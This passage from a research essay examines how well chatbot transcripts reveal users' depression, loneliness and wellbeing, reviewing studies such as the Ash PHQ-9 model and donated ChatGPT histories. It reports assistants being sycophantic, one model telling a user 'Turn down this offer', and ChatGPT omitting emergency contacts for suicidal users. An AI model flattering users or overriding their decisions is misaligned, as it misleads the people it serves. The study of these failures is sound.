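The firmer findings concern what ChatGPT wrote, which anyone can check by reading the replies. In at least five conversations, people brought up suicidal thoughts or other problems that called for professional help, and in all but one of these ChatGPT failed to provide relevant emergency contacts. It is harder to confirm what the users did next, and de Wynter says that it is difficult to evaluate a service's real-world consequences from chat transcripts alone.

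### Following people over time

A judge that reads one conversation at a time can't tell whether anyone is getting better. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations in isolation and regard this as an important limitation, because a user may describe the result of advice in a different chat weeks later. Even if a sample like theirs included both of Ruth's conversations, her remark about waking at four and her question about a start date would seem to come from two unrelated people.

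Comparing different users in different months is a poor substitute for following the same users over time. Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had submitted with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Potential for harm and signs of vulnerability both became more common over the year. A shift towards riskier subjects can't explain all of the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

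The researchers considered several other explanations. Users might have been in more trouble than before, though the researchers thought this unlikely. Users might have become more comfortable telling Claude about trouble they already had. Different people might have started sending feedback, perhaps because better models left fewer ordinary failures to complain about. New versions of Claude also came out around the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

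These possibilities closely match the four things that shape a transcript (the user's life, the topic, disclosure and the assistant), plus a change in who was sending feedback. Half a million transcripts were not enough to separate them.

Whole histories are better because researchers can follow the same person over time. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT records under the right of access in European data protection law and donate them. The donations contain about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. The average donor had been active for 714 days and had 461 conversations, whereas nearly 95% of users in WildChat have only one conversation.

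Karnam and colleagues had GPT-4o label the subject of each conversation and ChatGPT's role in each exchange. The donors discussed a wider range of subjects with ChatGPT over time. The share who used it as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The share who revealed some personal information also rose, from 60–70% early on to more than 90%. A dataset with only one conversation from each person could not have shown these changes in people's habits.

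A whole history would link Ruth's two conversations. It would also show the judge whether she mentioned her sleep before she lost her job. If she had often brought it up, in good times as well as bad, her silence about it in April would mean more than if she had mentioned it only once.

But the histories also show that transcripts can change a lot while the person's life stays the same. The donors used ChatGPT as a companion in about 35% of spoken exchanges but only 14% of others, so adding a voice feature could make users look lonelier simply by making their chats more personal. The assistant also partly chooses what the conversations are about. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, the share of conversations in which donors took up at least one of the model's suggestions for continuing rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

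Some of the labels are also rough. On a sample of 50 conversations, GPT-4o's labels matched people's labels about 77% of the time on average. Karnam and colleagues counted a message as a possible sign that the user was treating ChatGPT like a human if it contained "please" or addressed ChatGPT as "you", and "you" appeared in 72% of the messages they counted. But someone who types "can you shorten this" may not be thinking of ChatGPT as a person. The researchers reasonably suggest that a wider range of subjects may reflect growing trust and reliance, but people may also have found that the newer models were better at more things.

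Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part, so the study excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT for a month and gave up. The accompanying survey asked about chatbot use and demographics, and the analysis contains no measure from outside the transcripts of how donors' lives were going. Since the researchers were already in touch with these 300 people and paying them, a short wellbeing questionnaire would have been cheap to add and very useful.

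### Scoring the assistant's conduct

The assistant is easier to judge than the user, because the transcript contains everything the assistant wrote. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do about something in their own lives. Three-quarters of these concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

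A model then classified whether Claude had been sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people or praised them more than it should. For example, Claude might tell someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. The model labeled 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic, and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when the user had pushed back against Claude and 9% when they hadn't.

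Developers can use findings like these to improve their models. Anthropic created practice scenarios from the kinds of pushback that had made Claude sycophantic, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. In a test that started from conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The company says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

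We can't tell from this whether users' relationships improved. Anthropic says transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. About 22% of users mentioned also turning to friends, family, professionals or other sources, but others may have done so without mentioning it. The company thinks interviewing people after they receive guidance would be a promising way to find out what they did with it.

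ImpactBench uses simulated users and measures only how assistants behave. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built it by turning the contents of 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics, each recording whether a particular behaviour occurs in a conversation. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery. A model wrote three situations for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. The researchers ran ten assistants through every version, producing 48,540 conversations.

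Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, with a private goal of drawing out a failure and instructions for particular moments, such as mentioning a deadline in the third message. GPT-5.6 Luna then read each conversation and judged whether the behaviour was present. The assistants showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. In one conversation, the simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable but stagnant job against an offer that meant moving away from family and friends. The assistant first offered a balanced way to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer."

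Outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and their majority view matched the judge's verdict in 83.3% of cases. Two raters who guess will also agree some of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. The kappa between the judge and the majority was 0.667, which implies that they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance.

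But the experts often disagreed with one another. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* adds that the panel gave 297 ratings covering 18 of the metrics. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the metric. Some of these behaviours seem to be hard for anyone to identify consistently, and taking a majority vote hides this. The judge wasn't fully consistent either. It rated the same 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them.

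In simulations, every assistant talks to the same characters with the same troubles, so a difference between two assistants' scores can't arise because one of them attracts unhappier users, as it can in studies of real conversations. But simulated users have no lives that could change. MIT Media Lab calls the metrics "behavioral proxies" and says that an assistant can pass a metric for supporting people's agency without anyone becoming more autonomous. The scores also don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, since the simulated users were trying to provoke it.

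To connect such a score with people's lives, researchers would have to show that users fare better when their assistants score well. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research that links some of the behaviours to outcomes such as dependence and weaker critical thinking, but they also rely on expert judgment about what is good for people. The benchmark counts "Turn down this offer" as a failure whether or not the offer was bad, though experts may well be right that an assistant should help people decide for themselves.

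## Studies that check transcript estimates against questionnaires

Researchers need to give users a questionnaire to find out how often the labels they assign from transcripts are right about those users. Tieleman and colleagues ran the most direct test of such labels against questionnaires, on users of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot.

### Estimating depression from a week of chat

All seven researchers work for Slingshot AI, which would profit from being able to monitor depression without questionnaires. They report the model's errors in detail, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

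The study covers 3,953 people who filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash and then exchanged at least 10 messages with it in the first week (median 80). Their average score was 16 out of 27, and 82% scored 10 or more, so they were far more depressed than the general public. Most Ash users never complete the questionnaire. The model is meant mainly for those users, who may differ from the people it was tested on.

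The PHQ-9 asks about the previous two weeks, so the model had to use people's chats to estimate how they had been before they started chatting. If someone felt better by the fourth day, a correct reading of the chat would count as an error. But the questionnaire may have made the task easier, because people who have just answered questions about their sleep and appetite may be more likely to mention them in the chat.

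Tieleman and colleagues adapted Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model, to estimate a user's PHQ-9 total from their conversations. They trained it on 3,111 users, used another 420 to choose which saved copy of the model to keep, and tested it on the remaining 422.

Few of the training users had low scores, so the model had few examples of how people write when they are not depressed. To get more, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read conversations from people who had skipped the questionnaire, and kept the people it estimated would score low. They then used their own model to label more users across the whole range, and updated these labels as the model improved. This brought the training set to 5,524 users. The machine-generated labels could pass one model's mistakes on to the next, but they couldn't distort the test, which used only people's own answers.

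The extra labels helped a little. A model trained only on real answers reached a correlation of 0.64 with the questionnaire. The final version, which averages the estimates of two models, reached 0.67, with a mean error of 3.98 points and an AUC of 0.88. When every severity band counts equally, the mean error fell from 4.67 points to 4.22, so the scarcer low scores probably gained most. Very low and very high scores remained the hardest to estimate:

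| Severity on the PHQ-9 | Users tested | Placed in the right band | Mean error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 29 | 1 (3%) | 6.4 |
| Mild (5–9) | 54 | 31 (57%) | 3.1 |
| Moderate (10–14) | 92 | 46 (50%) | 3.4 |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 120 | 54 (45%) | 3.1 |
| Severe (20–27) | 127 | 51 (40%) | 5.0 |

The model rated 10 of the 29 people with minimal symptoms as moderately depressed or worse, and 20 of the 127 severe cases as moderate or mild. Some of these errors may come from careless questionnaire answers that contradict the chats, but the overall pattern fits a model trained to keep its average error small. When a conversation gives little evidence either way, the safest guess is close to the group's average severity, which was high here.

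This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to know whether people are getting better. People who recover fully end up in the minimal band, where the model put almost nobody, so it would rate most of them as still mildly depressed and some as worse.

### Why the results fell between June and November

An earlier version of the paper, from June 2026, reported much better results on 842 held-out users, with a correlation of 0.80, a mean error of 2.6 points and an AUC of 0.91. Those estimates accounted for 64% of the variation in questionnaire scores, compared with 45% for the November estimates.

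In the November version, the researchers split 842 held-out users into two groups, one for choosing the model and one for testing it. They started from the standard Qwen model, whereas in June they had first trained it to simulate users in conversation. They also changed the set of machine-labelled examples.

If the researchers chose the June model by its results on the same 842 users, those results would have been somewhat inflated, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop. With 842 people, chance typically moves a correlation of this size by only 0.01 or 0.02, so picking the best-scoring of a dozen saved copies would add a few hundredths at most. Whatever else caused the drop, the November figures are more reliable because they come from a cleaner test.

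### From level to change

Each Ash user filled in the PHQ-9 only once, so the study couldn't test whether the model detects change. The June version nevertheless suggested that the model could support "tracking within-user changes over time". Clinicians commonly treat a 5-point change on the PHQ-9 as meaningful, but the model's mean error on a single estimate is not much smaller than that.

It is possible to work out roughly how well such a model would track change. Suppose its estimates correlate 0.67 with the questionnaire in both March and May, and that people's questionnaire scores on the two dates correlate 0.8 with each other, since most people who are depressed in March are still fairly depressed in May. Put the outcome, the estimate and the error on scales with a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of how widely values spread). Then, on each date:

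estimate = 0.67 × outcome + 0.74 × error

The value 0.74 is √(1 − 0.67²), the amount of error needed to produce a correlation of 0.67. Subtracting the March estimate from the May estimate gives the estimated change, which is part real change and part error.

The variance of a difference between two such quantities is 2 × (1 − their correlation). For the outcomes, this is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. If the errors on the two dates are independent, it is 2 for the errors. The two parts of the estimated change therefore have these variances:

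real change: 0.67² × 0.4 = 0.18

error: 0.74² × 2 = 1.10

The change in people's questionnaire answers makes up 0.18 of a total of 1.28, or 14%. The correlation between this change and the estimated change is the square root of that share, about 0.37. This is much lower than 0.67 because most of what the model gets right is how people differ from one another. Those differences are mostly still there in May, so subtracting cancels them but leaves the errors.

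Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because someone who always sounds gloomier than they feel will get an estimate that is too high on both dates, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes that error too. If the errors correlate 0.5, their part of the variance in estimated change falls by half, to 0.55, and the correlation between estimated and true change rises to about 0.50. If the errors correlated 0.8, as the outcomes themselves do, the model would estimate change as well as it estimates level.

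The errors should be fairly stable if a person keeps talking about the same things to the same assistant. They will be less stable if the person talks about a divorce in March and a spreadsheet in May, or if the developer replaces the assistant in between.

A correlation of 0.37 is poor for judging an individual user. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, and scores are as spread out as the Ash users' were, about 31% of people who had really improved by 5 points would get a second estimate no lower than their first. That share falls to about 24% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

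Averaging over thousands of users would remove most of the random error but not the pull towards the middle. On the same assumptions, a model that minimizes its squared error would estimate a true average improvement of 5 points as a little over 2. A developer could correct for this if it knew how strong the pull was, but measuring that would require questionnaires from the same people on two dates.

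### Earlier estimates of depression from text

Researchers were estimating depression from people's writing long before they had chatbot conversations to study. Early studies of social media counted features such as uses of "I" and absolute words like "always", and later ones used language models. Tieleman and colleagues collect many of the results, which suggest that accuracy depends heavily on why the person was writing.

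Estimating people's state from their writing is easiest when they have been asked about it directly. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2025) used paragraphs in which 955 people answered whether they had been depressed over the past two weeks, following instructions to write about whatever best showed their state. GPT-4 then estimated each person's PHQ-9 answers. On 209 paragraphs that two psychologists had also rated, GPT-4's total scores correlated 0.70 with people's own answers and about 0.81 with the psychologists' ratings. The psychologists' ratings correlated 0.83 with each other.

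GPT-4 therefore read the paragraphs about as well as an expert would, and it and the experts agreed with each other more than with the people who wrote them. GPT-5 agreed slightly less with the questionnaire than GPT-4 did. If the experts have much the same trouble as the models, it is probably because the paragraphs leave things out.

Ganesan and colleagues compared GPT-4's estimates of single symptoms with people's questionnaire answers. People explicitly mentioned a symptom in only about a quarter of the possible cases. The correlation between GPT-4's estimates and people's answers was 0.18 higher, on average, when the text mentioned the symptom. When it didn't, GPT-4 inferred the symptom mainly from low mood and loss of interest. That is a sensible way to guess how well someone is sleeping, but it worked badly for suicidal thoughts, which people mentioned in fewer than 6% of paragraphs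 and which were hard to infer from anything else. An average wellbeing score could therefore look reasonable while missing suicidal thoughts.

The table lists these results alongside others that Tieleman and colleagues report. The studies used different questionnaires and groups of people, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the person wrote or said | People | Agreement with the outcome measure |
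|---|---|---|
| A paragraph about whether they were depressed | 209 | r = 0.70 |
| A week of conversation with Ash | 422 | r = 0.67 |
| Psychotherapy sessions | 124 | r = 0.45 |
| Facebook posts, White users | 868 in the whole study | r = 0.39 |
| Facebook posts, Black users | same study | r = 0.13 |
| Text messages | 120 | r = 0.29 |
| Instagram posts | 749 | AUC = 0.63 |

In the Facebook study, researchers trained the model on White users' posts, and it did moderately well on other White users but nearly failed on Black users. Some words are evidently more closely associated with depression in one group than in the other. If a developer reported a single correlation for all its users, that figure could hide a group for whom the score is almost meaningless. The average score might also change when the mix of users changed, even if nobody's mood did. The developer can easily check for both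 problems by surveying enough people in each group, but it can't find them by reading more transcripts.

*LLMs Underperform on Classifying Anxiety and Depression Using Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested several models on 3,503 therapy session transcripts and found that they all did poorly, even though people attend therapy to discuss their problems. The newer models did not clearly improve on a much simpler method. This is weak evidence about what models can do now, because the most recent one tested was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 and the researchers had removed words such as "anxiety" and "depression" from the text. The study also took its correct answers from clinicians' notes of the main reason for each session, so a depressed client whose session was filed under another problem would count as not depressed.

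When the researchers in that study read 100 of the failures, they often found clients talking about everyday matters or about someone else's troubles, such as a relative's mental illness. This observation will probably still be relevant when the study's models are outdated, because people bring other people's problems to chatbots too. A user who asks how to help a depressed sister will write a lot about depression, and a judge has to work out who is depressed.

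Some high scores came from a flaw in the data. The most widely used test set contains interviews in which a virtual interviewer, operated by a person, asks a fixed set of questions. The best models that read only the text come within about 3.6 points of participants' scores on the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts. But Tieleman and colleagues note that, according to later research, many models built on these interviews got their accuracy from the interviewer's prompts rather than from what participants said. The interviewer presumably follows up when a participant mentions a problem, so a model can identify depressed participants from the interviewer's questions.

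An assistant's replies could give a judge the same shortcut. The Ash model's input appears to have included Ash's replies. If the model relied partly on how Ash responded to people in distress, it might become less accurate after an update that changed those responses.

### Loneliness and emotional use of ChatGPT

There is less evidence on loneliness and emotional reliance on a chatbot than on depression, which has a standard questionnaire and decades of research behind it. The main study comparing transcript estimates with questionnaires for these is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

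The researchers wrote 25 automatic classifiers, each a prompt with one question about a conversation for a language model to answer. Five cover the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 check for specific behaviors, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling the user "honey". OpenAI compared the results with pop-up survey answers from about 400 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode who spoke mostly English in their chats.

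People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered both the broad classifiers and the ones for expressing affection, seeking support and treating the assistant as human. This is decent evidence that the classifiers detect something real about how people relate to ChatGPT. But the researchers report averages for each survey answer, which don't show how often a classifier would be right about one person.

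Phang and colleagues also take the link as evidence that such cues can be useful signals of people's wellbeing. That seems too strong, because the survey mostly asked how people saw ChatGPT, not how their lives were going. For example, someone who calls a chatbot a friend can also have plenty of human friends.

The same team tested the classifiers more rigorously in a four-week randomized trial, in which 981 participants completed established questionnaires. Participants who were lonelier at the start, or had less contact with family and friends, showed more emotional cues in their conversations. The researchers found no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use, although they had written classifiers for both. The transcripts could therefore be used to learn something about how lonely participants were, but little about whether their relationship with the chatbot was unhealthy,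 even though one might expect that to be easier to see in a chat.

The trial also shows how strongly the topic affects a transcript score. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to discuss personal questions, such as their most treasured memory, and others to discuss practical ones, such as how to budget. The classifiers flagged the personal group more often. Random assignment should have made the groups' lives about the same at the start, so the difference must come largely from the assigned topics.

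In ordinary use, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. In the trial, which assigned users to voice at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice led users to show more emotional cues. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Without the trial, a developer comparing transcripts from its voice and text users might conclude that voice was making people needy.

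OpenAI also followed heavy voice users for about three months. The share of conversations with emotional cues stayed flat or fell for most users and rose for a few. Phang and colleagues say they lack the information to tell whether the model or something else in people's lives caused the increases. A second survey would at least have shown whether people whose conversations sounded lonelier had become lonelier.

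### Inferring personality from interviews

Estimating personality is a useful test of how much a model can learn about someone from conversations about other things. Personality isn't an offline outcome in the same sense as depression, though, because a developer wouldn't expect an assistant to change it.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. In the same session, 518 of them completed a questionnaire about themselves. It had ten statements, such as "tends to be lazy", with two for each of five broad traits. Three language models then estimated the participants' answers from the interviews.

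The highest correlation for any statement was 0.27, for laziness, and the highest for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Several correlations were negative. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference. Correlations were close to zero when the models read only the first 100 or so words, and highest when they read about 1,000. Reading the whole interview gave no further improvement.

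Yet the estimates were very consistent when the researchers ran a model on the same interviews three times. Its ratings of each trait agreed at between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer that checked its judge only by running it twice would have concluded that it worked well. An earlier paper, *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), found that models did better when they first estimated the answers to the individual statements and then calculated the traits from those answers. A developer could easily do the same with the nine items of the PHQ-9.

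The models were fairly small, and today's would probably do better. A ten-statement questionnaire is also a crude measure of personality, which limits how closely any estimate can agree with it. But part of the difficulty is the same as with Ruth's CV. The interviewers hadn't asked people whether they were lazy, so most interviews probably contained little about it.

### From a mental health app to a general assistant

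Ash users came to talk about how they felt, but most people use a general assistant for other things. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing ordinary use in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, 187,093 conversations in all, and had each person complete the PHQ-8 questionnaire, on which 195 scored 10 or more.

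These people did use ChatGPT differently. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of their conversations, compared with 3.1% for everyone else. A larger share of their conversations took place between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%), and a larger share suggested loneliness (2.2% against 0.8%). They also used words like "I" and "me" more often, which is consistent with earlier research on social media.

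None of these differences is large enough to pick out individuals. The best model for predicting who scored 10 or more had an AUC of 0.591, not far above the 0.50 of random guessing. It identified 49% of the people who scored that high. Of everyone it flagged, 34% had scored 10 or more, compared with 25% of the whole group. Sehgal and colleagues call this performance "insufficient for screening".

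The gap between 0.591 and Ash's 0.88 is probably due partly to differences in method, not only to the kind of conversation. Sehgal and colleagues made their predictions with a simple statistical model based on the frequencies of words and groups of words, rather than having a language model read the histories and estimate a score. Their model also used each person's entire history, typically more than a year, to predict how they had felt in the past two weeks. A strong current model reading recent conversations in full would very likely do better, but it is hard to say how much.

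One limit is the small number of relevant conversations. In the two weeks before the survey, 128 of the 766 people had no conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest typically had seven. Even among those who scored 10 or more, only 6.7% of conversations in that period were about mental health, or roughly one such conversation per person a month. The study also excluded people who used ChatGPT less than once a week, who would have even fewer conversations to analyze.

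A better judge might make more use of indirect signs. Frequent messages at four in the morning may be a sign of poor sleep, though Sehgal and colleagues point out that they could also come from shift work or looking after someone. The language of ChatGPT's replies also varied with the user's depression score, so a judge might be somewhat more accurate if it read the replies as well as the user's messages.

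The difference in who uses the two products matters even if a model has the same error rates on both. At the threshold of 10, the Ash model correctly flagged 92% of people who scored at or above it and wrongly flagged 36% of those below. Few Ash users score below 10, so only about one in eleven of those flagged is a false alarm. Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 users of a general assistant, of whom 250 score 10 or more. The model would correctly flag 230 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 750, so more than half of the people flagged would be false alarms.

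The scores themselves would also be off. In the ChatGPT study, the 571 people below the threshold had an average PHQ-8 score of 3.8, so a lot of ordinary users are in or near the minimal range, where the Ash model was off by more than 6 points on average. Training on general users would correct much of this error by pulling estimates towards a lower average. But the model would then tend to underestimate the scores of the minority who are seriously depressed, especially those who only ask about practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

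Sehgal and colleagues measured depression only once per person, so their data can't show whether any model could detect improvement. They already have most of what they would need to test this. If the same people completed the questionnaire again a few months later and donated their newer conversations, researchers could have a current model estimate both scores and compare the estimated changes with the measured ones.

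## What users tell a chatbot and who keeps talking

Even that study would cover only people still using ChatGPT, and only what they chose to type. Every transcript score has the same two limits, because a judge can detect a change in someone's life only if the person returns to the chat afterward and mentions it.

### Confiding in a machine

People may find it easier to admit something embarrassing to a machine than to another person. In *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), researchers recruited 239 people for a health interview with a virtual human, an animated character that asked questions aloud, nodded and expressed sympathy. They told some participants that software ran the character and others that a colleague in another room was operating it. Independently of what they told participants, they also varied whether software or a person actually controlled the character.

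Participants who believed that software operated the character reported less fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6 on a questionnaire) and less effort to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8) than those who believed a person did. Who actually operated it made no difference to either result. The gaps are modest, and they concern how people felt about opening up, not how much they disclosed. The researchers also excluded participants who didn't believe what they had been told about the operator, which may have made the two groups less alike. But people also disclosed more when they thought they were talking only to a computer, according to a journal paper led by Lucas and covered in Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* Lucas and her co-authors attributed this to the sense that "no one is observing or judging".

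Annabell Ho and two colleagues got a different result in 2018, according to Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Their participants, 98 people according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, talked online about either their feelings or their schedule for the day. The researchers told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, though it was always a person. Participants who thought they were talking to a chatbot revealed just as much as the others and got the same emotional benefit. But Ho's doctoral thesis (2018) reports that disclosure did depend on who people thought their partner was.

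Findings on newer chatbots are also mixed. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the doctor or chatbot asking whether they ever saw or heard things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, and many people in the group with the texting doctor seem to have thought they were dealing with a machine.

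People's guesses about what they would tell a chatbot may also be inaccurate. In the field study *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), people who kept a diary with a language model told it about anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative, and reported sharing more than they normally would with other people. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, participants overshared with an interview chatbot on a sensitive topic. When an AI tool helped them edit the transcript afterwards, they removed some of the personal details.

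My reading of this would be too confident if it named a single effect of talking to a machine.

How much people disclose seems to depend on how sensitive the subject is, whom they trust and how the product is presented. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports a modest effect opposite to Lucas's, and *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which users disclosed more to human-like, empathetic chatbots. A developer therefore can't use a disclosure rate from one of these experiments to estimate how many users have a problem from the number who mention it.

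Candour can also change with the medium and over time. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, people admitted to more behaviour that others might frown on, such as rarely exercising, by text than by voice, and more to automated interviewers than to human ones. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which, over repeated sessions, people gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves to a virtual human but less flattering ones to a text-based system. If users of a text assistant also grow more candid, their transcripts will get gloomier over the months even if their lives stay the same.

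### What gets into a chat and what stays out

An honest user can still leave a misleading record if he chats only at certain times. Suppose a man has one bad evening a week and opens the chat only on those evenings. After ten weeks his transcripts contain ten bad evenings, though he was fine on the other sixty days. A questionnaire that arrives on a date he didn't choose is less likely to overrepresent his bad evenings.

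Memory affects both questionnaires and chat transcripts. The PHQ-9 asks people to recall the past two weeks, whereas a user who writes at four in the morning that they are awake doesn't have to remember anything. But users also describe their past in chats, and one who writes during a bad evening that they have felt this way for months may be remembering those months as worse than they were.

Relationships are especially hard to judge because a transcript contains only one person's account. A woman who writes that her brother never calls may have a neglectful brother, or she may not have answered his messages. She is also more likely to bring him up after a quarrel than after a pleasant lunch.

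A judge may mistake another person's troubles for the user's, as when someone asks about a depressed sister, or miss the user's own troubles when they ask "for a friend" but mean themselves. A despairing character in a role-play may reveal nothing about the person typing, but discarding all role-play would lose information about users. In *Alter egos alter engagement*, people who took on another perspective when writing to a wellbeing chatbot disclosed more, and more deeply, than those who didn't.

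The most common problem is probably that users never mention how their lives are going. People do reveal personal details while using a chatbot for practical tasks. *Personally speaking* reports on 114 recorded sessions between 33 people and a task-oriented assistant. The researchers identified possible personal disclosures from 28 people, ranging from 1 to 37 per person with a median of 5.5, and none from the other five.

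Silence about a problem also means more in some conversations than in others. Suppose 30% of users sleep badly. If half of them would mention it in a personal conversation, a user who doesn't mention it in one has about an 18% chance of sleeping badly. If only 5% of them would mention it while asking for help with code, a user who doesn't mention it there still has about a 29% chance. The judge has learned almost nothing about the user's sleep from the coding chat, and should report that instead of treating silence as evidence that the user sleeps well.

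### When the chat contradicts the questionnaire

Tieleman and colleagues checked how often Ash users' conversations conflicted with their PHQ-9 answers. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcripts and PHQ-9 answers of 750 users from the training set and told it to look equally hard for evidence for and against each score. It then classified each score as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. A score counted as contradicted only if the conversations suggested a clearly different level of depression.

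| Severity on the PHQ-9 | Transcripts checked | Contradicted the score | Same answer to all nine items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51 | 17 (33.3%) | 13 (25.5%) |
| Mild | 180 | 37 (20.6%) | 11 (6.1%) |
| Moderate | 178 | 5 (2.8%) | 0 |
| Moderately severe | 167 | 4 (2.4%) | 6 (3.6%) |
| Severe | 174 | 13 (7.5%) | 23 (13.2%) |
| All | 750 | 76 (10.1%) | 53 (7.1%) |

The sample contained a larger share of low scorers than the full group of users who completed the questionnaire. If the sample had matched the full group's mix of scores, the overall rate would have been about 8%.

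In the minimal band, a contradiction can only mean that the person seemed more depressed in the chat than on the form. Thirteen people in this band answered "not at all" to all nine items. Some may have been well, but others may have clicked through the questions quickly to start using the app.

Tieleman and colleagues treat identical answers to all nine questions as a possible sign of carelessness, and note that they are rarest in the middle of the scale, where their model is most accurate. This is partly because nine identical answers can only add up to 0, 9, 18 or 27, and none of these totals falls in the moderate band (10 to 14).

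The contradictions are better evidence of a problem, but some may be the auditing model's mistakes, and the researchers don't report having people check its judgments. A person can be grieving or anxious without being depressed, and a model might mistake that distress for depression. Some people's lives may also have changed after they filled in the form, since they did so before their first conversation.

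Misleading questionnaire scores also can't explain most of the Ash model's errors on users with few symptoms. If a third of the 29 test users in the minimal band had misleading scores, as the audit suggests, about 19 would still have had accurate ones. The model placed only one of the 29 in that band.

When a user's answers on a form seem to conflict with her chats, which to believe depends on what she said. If she answers "not at all" to a question about trouble sleeping and writes the next day that she hasn't slept properly for weeks, the chat is more convincing, because her statement is specific and covers the same period, and she has little reason to make it up. If she reports bad sleep on the form and never mentions it in the chat, the form is more convincing, because it includes a question about sleep and the chatbot may not have asked. A user can also chat cheerfully about a holiday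 and truthfully report on the form that she feels low most days.

A questionnaire is better than chat transcripts for comparing people, or the same person in March and May, because everyone answers the same questions about the same length of time. But a form with nine zeroes from a new user of a mental health app deserves some suspicion. If the questionnaire and the transcripts seriously contradict each other, it is sensible to ask the person again or have a clinician talk to them, instead of deciding in advance that one source is right.

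### Problems that people hide from forms

Supporters of transcript scores can use the contradictions to argue for the method. If people admit problems to a chatbot that they hide on forms and from doctors, they may be more honest in transcripts.

Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tested something close to this with American soldiers, who may fear that reporting psychological problems will hurt their careers. They asked 24 members of the National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form (which goes into their military health record), 0.33 on an anonymous version and 0.79 to a virtual interviewer.

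The interviewer's questions were more open than the form's, which could explain part of the gap, so the researchers used the same wording for both in a second study. The 126 soldiers and veterans in that study reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form, a difference that could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.08). The gap was clearer among those who scored low on a separate questionnaire about post-traumatic stress, who reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form, and there was no gap among high scorers.

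In the Ash audit, too, contradictions were most common among people who reported few symptoms. The pattern could arise because some low scorers played down their problems. But people who report almost nothing on a form also have little room to report less in an interview. And everyone completed the anonymous form first, so they had more time to think of examples before the interviewer asked.

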